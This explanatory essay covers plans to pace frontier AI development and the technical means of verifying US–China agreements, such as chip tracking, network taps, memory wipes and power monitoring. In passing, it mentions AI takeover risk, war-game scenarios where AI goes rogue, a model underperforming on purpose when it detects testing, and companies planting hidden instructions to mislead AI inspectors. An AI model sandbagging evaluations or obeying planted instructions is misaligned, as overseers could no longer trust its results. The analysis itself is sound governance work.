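The most ambitious proposal is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum probability. A company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was ten times less efficient. The group thinks this would be the best system if governments ran it well. But the estimates are subjective, so companies would press the assessors to lower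 them, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of compute is cruder but applies to every company equally.

The group's example shows another difficulty with a risk limit. It assumes three frontier companies and eighteen months between AI that automates coding and top-expert-level AI. At full speed, the risk of a takeover is 75 percent. To reduce this to about 40 percent, each company may incur a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. If every company ran right up to the limit for eighteen months, the total would be

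1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent.

But regulation is supposed to make this period longer. If it lasted three years, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 66 percent, not much better than having no regulation. Regulators would need to halve the limit, or set one for the whole period.

### Would China catch up?

The main objection to regulating at home first is that China would keep developing AI and, by MIRI's estimate, catch up in about six months if America paused completely.

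The AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough estimate of a partial slowdown's effect. Kokotajlo guesses that American companies use about half their compute for research and training. Under the 70 and 25 percent rules, 5 percent would go to capabilities. The group assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, so the effective total would be 10 percent, a fivefold cut from the current half. If a tenfold cut makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, as the group estimates, a fivefold cut makes it about 3.5 times slower, since 6^(log₁₀ 5) ≈ 3.5.

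China would then have about as much compute for capabilities research as the United States. The European forecast discussed earlier projects that America will host 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of the decade and China 15 percent. On those figures, 10 percent of America's share would be 7 percent of the world total, while Chinese companies would have 7.5 percent if they kept using half of theirs for research. Kokotajlo has suggested a milder rule that would let companies use 20 percent for research and training. That would leave America with nearly twice China's research compute and, by the same formula, roughly halve the speed of an American intelligence explosion.

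The usual reply is that slowing America also slows China. Chinese companies copy American ideas, some of which are visible to everyone, such as Anthropic's investment in coding agents. They also train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the US AI companies and gets their secrets. He therefore thinks that slowing America alone is the most effective way to slow China.

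This reply is strongest while China is well behind. As China closes the gap, it has less to copy, and once it catches up, it must make its own discoveries with whatever compute it has. America could therefore use up some of its lead fairly safely, but it couldn't maintain a strict limit for years unless China adopted one too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and argues that safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is plausible for rules about testing and disclosure, but hard to believe for a rule that diverted four-fifths of American research compute.

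The AI Futures Project would adjust American limits in response to what China does. The United States would begin with the lowest risk it could achieve alone, tighten its rules if China regulated its own companies, and relax them if China sped up. This gives China a reason to follow, but the United States would have to know how fast China was developing AI. Without inspections, it would depend on spies and what Chinese companies chose to release.

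A domestic regulator would also need enough power to stop the largest American companies, and a president might abuse this power. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions. He would rather create such checks in advance than have the president and the companies struggle for control during a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out another approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert damage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each country would expect this and hold back,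 without having to sign a treaty or admit inspectors.

Deterrence under MAIM differs from *AI 2040*'s Plan B because either side can stop the other. In Plan B, the United States attacks Chinese AI while continuing to develop its own. Mowshowitz describes Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM, though the two sides would agree to that arrangement beforehand.

The main objection is that rivals wouldn't know when to strike. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one training a harmless model. A country that strikes too early may start a war over a harmless model, but if it waits for proof, the AI may already be too capable to stop. The AI Futures Project's war games give some reason to expect delay. The group has run about 100, most of which start a few months before AI research is automated. Players representing the United States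 and China have repeatedly agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. Players may be slower or quicker than real leaders, and the group designed the games around its own view of AI. Still, the result is some evidence against a policy that depends on acting in time.

Supporters can reply that spies see much more than outsiders do. If Kokotajlo is right about Chinese intelligence, Beijing may already know a good deal about what American companies are training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want countries to make clear how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A country could begin with minor sabotage before it was certain enough to bomb a target.

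These measures would make a mistaken war less likely, but they don't make the warning signs much clearer. A spy can steal the plans for a training run without knowing whether the resulting model will be dangerous, since the developers may not know either. Deterrence also depends on the leaky security that Barnett and Scher describe. If American companies kept Chinese spies out, China might strike on weaker evidence.

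Sabotage also doesn't destroy the engineers' knowledge. After an attack, they could build another data centre and would have good reason to hide it. MAIM might therefore give states enough time to negotiate an agreement, but it seems a poor substitute for one.

### Why China might accept a deal

Kokotajlo doesn't expect China's current leaders to want Plan A. He told 80,000 Hours that they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side, in AI as in other fields. As long as they believe both, they will think they are better off without a deal.

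More incidents like the Hugging Face hack might persuade China's leaders that AI is hard to control. Or they might realise that America's larger supply of compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. Even if China could catch up six months later, America might be able to overpower it in the meantime. That risk could make China want a deal even if its leaders never came to fear AI itself.

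Under Plan A, America would publish its research and give up its lead in algorithms, which would be a real concession to China. In return, the version in *AI 2040* locks in some of America's lead in compute. Kokotajlo doesn't have a strong view about the exact terms and says negotiators could give either side more.

Domestic-first regulation makes this bargain harder in one way. China might sign because it fears losing, and it would have less to fear if America slowed down first. Kokotajlo would reduce this problem by starting talks at the same time, and he imagines telling China that it has about four weeks to negotiate similar rules. America could also threaten to speed up again. This threat would be more credible if the rules were temporary, but temporary rules would do less to convince China that America was serious.

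Kokotajlo tentatively thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. Americans may take loss of control more seriously, but a country in the lead finds it easier to believe that everything is under control. He tries to persuade national security officials by arguing that an American president or chief executive who controlled a superintelligence could make himself dictator, and that even someone who hoped to be that dictator should worry that a rival would do it first.

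Even if both governments wanted an agreement, American chip policy could still hinder one. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* notes that some planners want export controls to limit China's compute, while others want to remove them so that China stays dependent on American chips. Kokotajlo worries about smuggling, because if Beijing doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them, and Washington would suspect a secret project. He would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Enforcement would leave fewer chips unaccounted for but might make China more hostile. If the controls were repealed, Chinese companies could buy chips openly, but the United States would lose some of the lead in compute that might persuade China to negotiate.

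### How much will there was in 2026

The clearest demand came from inside the industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who supported the July letter on pacing AI. They asked only for help developing the tools, a much smaller request than a slowdown, and an official who still hopes America will win the race could grant it.

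In September Washington and Beijing announced a channel for discussing AI. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Also in September, leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing frontier AI development. None of this obliges a company to slow down. This kind of support helps Plans C and D, where companies decide for themselves how much of their lead to use for safety. Plan B would require the government to secure them a lead of one to three years.

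Governments can change their minds quickly, though. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to restricting exports of Anthropic's Claude and stopping its deployment, because it feared users could get around the model's safeguards. He finds this encouraging because it shows the government can act. It also shows how quickly a government can abandon its AI policy, which is a concern for an agreement that has to last ten years.

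Public pressure may produce a policy other than Plan A. One participant in the forum discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thinks recent momentum points much more towards a halt, and asks why campaigners don't use it to push for one. This is a good question, since a halt is easier to campaign for than a treaty with permits and a rising ceiling. But a government could also respond to this demand by banning new data centres at home, without ever negotiating with China.

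*Plan A by AI 2040* compares the situation with the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The commentary argues that this plan came reasonably close to working and that relations between the great powers are better now. It also raises a concern about timing, since the non-proliferation treaty came only in 1968 and nobody in this debate expects to have twenty-two years to reach an AI agreement. The commentary predicts that the US government will become mostly open to Plan A but will dislike the transparency rules, which would make it harder for America to dominate the world.

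Kokotajlo expects something similar. He thinks a major deal with China and a large slowdown are both unlikely, but that total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. The authors' 5 to 20 percent estimate covers Plan A "or something like it", so much of that probability may come from agreements that let companies keep more of their research secret.

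## What each agreement must verify, and when the tools could be ready

Governments can only rely on limits that they can check. The plans described so far would have inspectors check different things, which get harder in roughly this order:

| Claim to check | Main methods | Readiness | Agreement it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owners say | Factory records, visits, cameras | Could begin now | A cap on chips |
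| A site only runs existing models | Slow network links, memory wipes, network taps | Perhaps one to two years | A pause or halt in training |
| No training run exceeds a set size | Logs of chip use, repeating a sample of the work | A few years | A limit on training, as in MIRI's treaty |
| A training run follows agreed safety rules | Testing the model, checking how the company made it | Unknown, because the tests are immature | Plan A |
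| Nobody does forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Could begin now, with doubtful results | A ban on research |

Interviews could start immediately, but verifying research comes last because inspectors learn much more from counting chips than from asking scientists what they have been working on.

Most of the technical analysis comes from three long reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that most of the tools need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a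 violation and the layers were fully independent, together they would catch about 98 percent of violations. But only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. States could probably get around the chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that companies can split training among many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties have to cover this work. Even so, it concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology. It rates rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and suggests a few years might be enough. But it expects AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.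 Early research would make later inspections cheaper, which is a reason to start before governments have agreed on anything.

### Where the chips are

Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras so nobody could remove chips unnoticed. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and says it could begin almost immediately.

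Chips could also report their own locations. A chip would answer messages from several servers around the world, and its reply time would show the farthest it could be from each server. If a reply arrived within ten milliseconds, the chip would be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light. This would make most visits unnecessary. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Today's chips don't protect their keys well enough to stop a powerful state.

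Until tamper-proof chips are mature, cameras and guards can do much of the same work, but the host government has to allow them on site.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret buildings. Cheaters could scatter their chips among many small sites, which would be hard to find, but nearly all the chips have to come from a few factories.

If governments could do only this, they could still cap the number of chips and check some parts of a joint project. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because the partners can see how the project uses what they contribute.

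### Checking that a site only runs existing models

Verifying a pause in training requires more than counting chips, because companies can use the same chips for training and for inference. MIRI notes a growing market for chips specialised for inference, but a determined state might be able to train on those too. Chips designed to make training impossible would be better but would take years to design and manufacture, so for the first agreement, inspectors would have to add equipment to existing data centres.

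The simplest addition is a slow network link. Thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips answering customers mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, and that each group's outside link carries 10 million bytes a second. Sending one full update would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, the chips may need to do this every second. But a word takes only a few bytes, so the same link could carry over a million words a second to customers. (Video needs far more data, so video services would need a different arrangement.)

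Cheaters could use training methods that communicate less. If they compressed each update a hundredfold and sent one after every hundred steps, they would spend 1,000 seconds sending for every 100 seconds computing. Training would then be only about eleven times slower than usual, assuming it still worked. A slow link is therefore useful but probably not enough. Scher and Thiergart list progress in this kind of distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

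Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory regularly. They would fill the memory with random data, ask for randomly chosen pieces of it, and time the replies. If the operator had secretly kept a half-trained model on a machine, the machine wouldn't have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. After the check, the operator would reload an approved model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete inspection system, estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes and wiping its storage drives would take hours.

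Wiping the drives works well when links are slow, because cheaters lose any training progress made between two wipes unless they can send it out through the link in time. The chips can't serve customers during a wipe, which is a good reason not to wipe the drives every day.

### Taps and replays

The draft relies mainly on network taps, which copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The taps convert this traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if the data changed but don't reveal what the data are. Foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

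Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers run the declared model on the recorded questions and check that it gives the recorded answers. For the answers to match exactly, the operator must also have recorded the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips were handling at once, since these affect how the chips round numbers.

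Inspectors don't need to check very much of the traffic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,000 records gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. According to the draft, a government that wants to cheat secretly has to evade every check, because inspectors need to catch it only once.

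Taps cannot detect chips that train a model without sending anything out, because those chips leave no false records. Taps therefore have to be combined with memory wipes, or with another way to show that the chips had no spare time for such training.

It is also unclear who should build the tap. China would worry that an American tap was sending secrets home, and the United States would worry that a Chinese tap was forging the hashes. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust but, according to the draft, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by having each side use its own processors, with the two sets checking each other's hashes. The tap would have to capture all traffic into and out of the data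 centre, which can be millions of packets a second, without letting the operator hide much in it or the inspectors learn anything else from it.

If this design works, it removes a serious obstacle, which is the need for computers that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* includes a data centre verified by both sides in its scheme, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". But nobody has yet shown that the new design would survive an attack by a hostile government, and the working draft asks engineers to find its mistakes.

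A more intrusive device would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case, save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device would reveal more than a tap, but both sides would have to trust its processor.

### Measuring electricity

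Training also draws power in a recognisable, regular rhythm, because the chips repeatedly compute and then pause to exchange updates, often about once a second. An inspector can measure this rhythm from outside without seeing the operator's code or data.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this by clamping a current probe around the supply to one Nvidia H200 chip. Earlier software had learned to recognise training from labelled examples and was about 97 or 98 percent accurate, but in one study it caught only 43 percent of training disguised in a way it hadn't seen before. Kimpson instead recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work and had software flag any current that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training, some only about five seconds long, that he had hidden among ordinary customer requests, and it raised one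 false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are very good, but they come from one chip running a small model, with an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. They also depend on an honest recording of permitted work, which Kimpson used to set the alarm's sensitivity. When he added 18 samples of training (90 seconds in total) to the recording's 340 five-second samples, the software stopped detecting one of his disguised training runs altogether. It gave no warning and still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chip closely while making the recording, which also requires physical access.

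A probe on every chip would also be hard to install and maintain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter for a whole data centre. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods without a training run. The best disguise they found, wildly varying the amount of work in each training step, hid up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of these runs within a day. In small experiments, training this way took roughly two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

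The slowdown caused by hiding is more encouraging than the detection rates, because it would affect even a cheater who escaped detection. But nobody has tried the method on a real data centre, and it detects a rhythm that training shares with other work, so that work also sets it off.

### Is one to two years realistic?

The estimate of one to two years comes from *Introducing Plan A*. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

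The cost seems manageable. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, the estimated $5 billion would come to $25 for each. That might buy taps and meters that many chips share, though it wouldn't buy a tamper-proof computer for every chip. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the equipment would be cheap compared with the chips it monitored.

The timing is more doubtful. Many of the parts already exist, including optical splitters, power meters and the network taps that stock exchanges use. Someone still has to combine them, make enough of them, install them in rival powers' data centres, and have skilled attackers try to defeat them. One to two years may be enough for equipment that makes cheating slow and risky, but seems too short for equipment that either government would trust with its survival.

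The estimate also depends on when the work starts. If engineers began only after the two governments signed in 2029 and took two years, the pause in *AI 2040* would have to last until 2031 instead of ending in January 2030. Kokotajlo is therefore asking companies to start building retrofit kits now. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are already working on pilot systems. Amodo, which hosted the chip in Kimpson's test, builds verification hardware and would benefit from an agreement, so its optimism deserves some caution.

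### Limiting the size of a training run

Some agreements would let companies train models up to a certain size. Inspectors would then have to determine how large a model is being trained, not just whether training is happening.

Under the usual proposal, each data centre would record what its chips did and for how long. Inspectors would repeat a random sample of the work to check the record, then add up the chip time left unaccounted for. The site would be in compliance if that time was too little for a forbidden run.

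The lower the limit, the more accurate the books must be. At the speeds assumed in MIRI's treaty, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, or about 0.03 percent of a year. Thirty such runs a year could go unnoticed if the books were accurate only to 1 percent. A much higher limit would be easier to check with books, but it would allow more dangerous models. For a very low limit, it makes more sense to stop most sites from training at all and send inspectors to the few that have permission.

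Companies could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with only about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres and compare their records, since each site might look harmless by itself.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things governments could verify today or soon. That may be true when a company wants to prove its claims. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a powerful state is trying to cheat, consider this difficult to verify overall.

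### Checking that training is safe

Under Plan A, companies would keep building more capable models, so inspectors would have to know more than how much training had taken place. Baker and colleagues divide this into whether the company made the model from the data and code it declared, and whether the model has the properties the rules require.

The methods for checking ordinary use could help with the first question. Inspectors could repeat selected parts of the training and check whether they get the same result. This is harder than reproducing an answer given to a customer, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training and the taps would have to record at least a sample of it.

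Inspectors would answer the second question by testing the model. They could do this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This would let them test the model without copying its weights, and confirm that the company hadn't substituted a weaker one. Basic versions should be available soon, but today's chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a government.

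Better security wouldn't improve the tests themselves. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI was still improving faster than people's ability to evaluate it. An AI might also do badly on purpose if it could tell it was being tested. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof that a company followed a rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

Some safety rules are easier to check than others. Inspectors could check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing its hash with those on the list. They could probably also see whether an AI reasons in readable words. Deciding whether a new model belongs on the list is harder because it takes judgement. *A system overview* suggests that AI inspectors could help by reading the records inside the sealed computers, but a company might hide instructions in those records to mislead the AI inspectors.

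A government that could verify everything up to this point could therefore enforce a halt, but might still be unable to verify Plan A. Waiting for Plan A's tools before starting would be a mistake, since the first pause doesn't need most of them.

### Looking for forbidden research

Hardware is least useful for finding forbidden research. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. A few researchers working on paper or testing an idea on ordinary computers would be far below that level.

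Inspectors would have to rely on people. They could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and compare what they heard with their intelligence services' findings. This works better against large projects. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one of 200 people will report it that year, but only about a 10 percent chance that at least one of ten will. A careful government would choose loyal people, so the real chances could be lower.

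Good lie detectors would help enormously, but Baker and colleagues point out that governments could abuse them. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, Kokotajlo told a supporter of a ban on discussing research that it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety cases. Such a ban might also leave fewer outsiders able to recognise a violation.

An agreement that depends entirely on a research ban is therefore probably too hard to verify. A ban could still be worth having alongside limits on chips.

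### The share that inspectors can miss

Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks, but it gets harder as the number of chips grows. Suppose that both governments want to rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the Chinese project in one branch of *AI 2040*. The share of the world's chips that inspectors can afford to miss is

hidden stock to rule out ÷ world stock.

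Inspectors can miss at most 0.25 percent of the world's chips if there are 200 million, and 0.025 percent if there are 2 billion. At the fourfold annual growth that Plan A allows, the stock would grow from 200 million to 2 billion in about twenty months, and inspectors would have to cut the share they miss to a tenth in that time. If better algorithms meanwhile made 100,000 hidden chips as dangerous as 500,000 had been, inspectors could miss at most 0.005 percent.

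This overstates the difficulty in one way, because inspectors can register each new chip as it leaves the factory instead of searching for all 2 billion afresh. But they can miss very few. Suppose they have cut the number of missing old chips to 250,000, already a twelfth of what Alexander's estimate would leave. They could then lose only another 250,000 of the 1.8 billion new ones, or about one in 7,200. A factory might hide that many by exaggerating how many of its chips were defective.

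The same calculation applies to chips at declared sites. Secretly using 200 million declared chips for 0.25 percent of the time, or less than four minutes a day each, would provide as much computing power as 500,000 hidden chips. With 2 billion declared chips, it would take only about 22 seconds a day on each. Kimpson's probe could detect training that short on one chip. The slow links and memory wipes would also make it hard to combine so many short periods into one training run. Hidden chips would have neither restriction, so keeping chips from leaving the system probably matters more than accounting for every second of their use.

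If an agreement lets the number of chips grow quickly, inspections need to keep improving. Freezing the number avoids this need but leaves less margin if some chips are already hidden.

### Deciding what an alarm means

Even a reliable detector only shows that something unusual has happened. An official still has to decide whether it was cheating, and may have strong motives to decide that it wasn't. For example, a president who has staked an election on the agreement won't want to announce that it has failed. In one branch of *AI 2040*, regulators make a similar error of judgment when they approve a flawed safety case.

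False alarms make this worse. Kimpson and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent for each run they watched for a day. If inspectors monitored 1,000 sites at that rate, they would get about one false alarm a day. Suppose they thought there was a 1 percent chance that one of the sites was cheating, and that the meter would catch a cheater on 87 percent of days. An alarm on a given day would then have less than a 1 percent chance of being real.

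A second alarm at the same site the next day would raise the chance of cheating to nearly 90 percent if false alarms were independent. But they might not be, because a harmless machine with the same rhythm as training could set off the alarm every day. Officials could then believably blame the machine, and a government that wanted to cheat could install one on purpose.

*A system overview* warns that if inspectors accept every excuse, cheaters can pass off violations as faults, and if they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft cites the false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous evidence. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. It also recommends agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end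 by finding either a fault or deliberate cheating, but it doesn't say what those investigations would be.

Several independent kinds of evidence would also make a violation harder to explain away. An operator might blame a strange power reading on a harmless machine, but that wouldn't explain why the operator had also failed to produce the data matching a hash, or why an engineer had reported a secret training run.

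The two countries may not be equally able to investigate themselves. Friedman argues that China is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but much less suited to auditing independently and disclosing military-related work honestly. If he is right, American inspectors should receive data directly from the equipment instead of relying on reports from Chinese regulators. China would have reason to ask for the same, since an American regulator might also protect American companies.

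The best answer may be to require less interpretation. MIRI's treaty requires operators to switch off chips if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Nobody has to accuse a government of cheating, and the operator has a strong reason to explain the alarm quickly. These shutdowns need not be expensive. If one site in 1,000 had a false alarm each day and each investigation took ten days, about 1 percent of sites would be switched off at any time.

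This doesn't help with a suspicious, undeclared building. The inspectors have nothing to switch off there, and their government has to decide whether to demand entry and what to do if the other side refuses.

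## Whether a covert project could catch up

How hard a government should press to enter a suspicious building depends on how dangerous the work inside could become. One branch of *AI 2040* follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion calculated that this project would reach top-expert-level AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. In the main story, the legal projects get there soon after 2040, before the covert project would.

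The reader couldn't see why the covert project would need so long. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and in the scenario's version of an all-out race, companies build superintelligence in 2031. The project therefore starts about a year from superintelligence and can read everyone else's published research as it works. A member of the team replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it, but didn't dispute the reader's dates.

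To turn that reply into an estimate, we need to know how many chips the project has, how much a chip shortage slows research, how much the project gains from other people's work, and how likely someone is to discover the project in a given year.

### How many chips one country could hide

The published figures look inconsistent, partly because they are shares of different totals. The last column assumes 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, with 15 percent in China.

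| Figure | What it measures | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5 percent traceable | The share of existing chips that inspectors could find | 3 million worldwide, or 450,000 in China |
| 0.5 percent diverted | The team's median estimate for a competent Chinese project, as a share of world compute | 1 million |
| 500,000 hidden | The size of the project in one branch of the story | 500,000 |

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander first applies the 98.5 percent figure to all existing chips, but then imagines China hiding 1.5 percent of its own. The second reading gives 450,000 hidden chips, close to the number in the branch. A single country could hide 3 million only if it held nearly all the world's missing chips.

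The team's median estimate of one million chips would be more than 3 percent of China's stock, over twice what Alexander allows. The two figures may cover different chips, since a project could divert new chips as well as hide old ones. Either way, the project in the branch has half as many chips as the team's median, so it isn't a worst case.

One of the scenario's co-authors thinks an American covert project could probably divert a similar amount, though the team has studied this less closely. If the United States hosts 70 percent of the world's compute, as the European forecast projects, a million chips would be only 0.7 percent of its stock. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to track chips more precisely than American inspectors to rule out a project of the same size.

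All these estimates rely on sales records, so chips smuggled before the agreement are a particular problem. In indictments reported by The Spectator Australia, US prosecutors describe smugglers shipping servers with "billions of dollars" of restricted chips, which ended up in Hong Kong and mainland China. At $40,000 each, 500,000 H100s would cost $20 billion, so smuggling on this scale could supply a meaningful share of the chips for the project in the branch. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute, and they could start before China agrees to anything.

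### How much a shortage of chips slows research

The AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower has an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8, mostly because the group is unsure how fast software is improving now. If the same relation holds for larger cuts, then

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the gap in compute).

About half of the world's 200 million chips go to AI research in early 2029, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. If each tenfold reduction in chips slows research by a factor of 6, the covert project is slowed by a factor of 6^2.3, or about 62 (confidence interval about 18 to 120). A year of work would then take about 62 years, so a project that began in 2030 would finish in about 2092, or in about 2048 at the fast end of the interval.

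This is only an illustration, because the group's estimate is for a tenfold cut and nobody knows whether it holds for a 200-fold cut. A very small project might do worse than the formula suggests because some experiments need more chips than it owns. It might do better if its researchers learned to choose their experiments carefully.

The result also depends on how long the remaining work would have taken in a race. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which the group replaced with a newer model in December 2025, describes a software-driven intelligence explosion as a vast improvement in AI over months or years, mainly from using compute more efficiently. If racing companies would have needed three months, the covert project would finish in about 2045 under the same 62-fold slowdown. If they would have needed two years, the covert project would take more than a century.

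A 200-fold gap probably exaggerates the covert project's handicap, because no single company in a race would have all the world's research chips. In the comments on Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, a member of the team says the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading AI companies had before the deal, even if the government had prepared competently. A 30-fold gap would slow progress by a factor of about 14, or 6 to 22 across the interval. Fourteen years from 2030 is 2044, the date in the branch. But this calculation leaves out what the project could learn from published research.

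### What published research adds

Published algorithms help a covert project in two ways. They bring it closer to its goal directly, and they let its chips do more work, so that it can run more AI researchers and more experiments. The following table counts only the second benefit. It assumes that the project starts with a year of work left at racing speed, that its stock of chips never changes, and that published research multiplies what those chips can do by *g* each year. The project finishes after *T* years, where

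(*g*^(0.78*T*) − 1) ÷ (0.78 ln *g*) = slowdown at the start.

The 0.78 is log₁₀ 6, where the 6 comes from the group's estimate. Training efficiency has historically tripled each year, and it would grow 1.7-fold a year if regulation halved the pace of progress.

| Gap in compute at the start | No gain | 25 percent a year | 1.7-fold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold (500,000 chips against all research chips) | 62 years | 14 years | 8 years | 5 years |
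| 100-fold (1 million chips against all research chips) | 36 years | 11 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 30-fold (against the leading companies before the deal) | 14 years | 7 years | 5 years | 3 years |

With a 200-fold gap, a gain of 25 percent a year would bring the finish forward from 2092 to 2044. This may be roughly why the scenario's project finishes so much sooner than the simple formula suggests, though the group's model is more detailed and may assume a different rate. With a 30-fold gap, the same gain would bring the finish forward to 2037, before the legal projects are ready. The date in the branch therefore seems to require either a very large gap or very little outside help.

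The table is more worrying if governments are bad at slowing algorithmic progress. The critic who wrote the story about the Indian company doubted that they could slow it by more than a factor of two. With a twofold slowdown, all three projects would finish before 2040.

Some published research would be useless to a small project. The co-author estimates that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak in a usable form under Plan A's transparency rules. With a 200-fold gap and progress at half the historical rate, losing the other third would delay the project's finish from about 2038 to 2040, which helps but doesn't provide a comfortable margin.

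Without published research, the confidence interval for the effect of compute implies that a covert project would take 18 to 120 years to finish. If published research improves algorithms by 25 percent a year, the range narrows to about 10 to 16 years. Better estimates of how fast public algorithms will improve would then help more than better estimates of how compute affects research.

Better chips would speed up the project too. The group estimates that doubling the project's compute would make it about 1.7 times faster. But governments can guard new chips as they leave the factory, and a project that couldn't get replacements would lose compute as its old chips failed. Published algorithms are a harder problem for Plan A than better chips.

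### The chance of finishing undetected

A slow project also gives other countries more time to find it. In the comments on Mowshowitz's survey, the team member puts the chance that a project like this would reach top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. This combines two judgements:

chance of success = chance of being fast enough × chance that nobody finds it first.

Very different beliefs can produce the same chance of success. If the project has a 50 percent chance of being fast enough and other countries have a 15 percent chance of discovering it each year, its chance of success over ten years is about 10 percent. The result is also about 10 percent if those chances are 20 percent and 7 percent. Someone with the first set of beliefs should worry more about leaked algorithms, and someone with the second about weak intelligence gathering.

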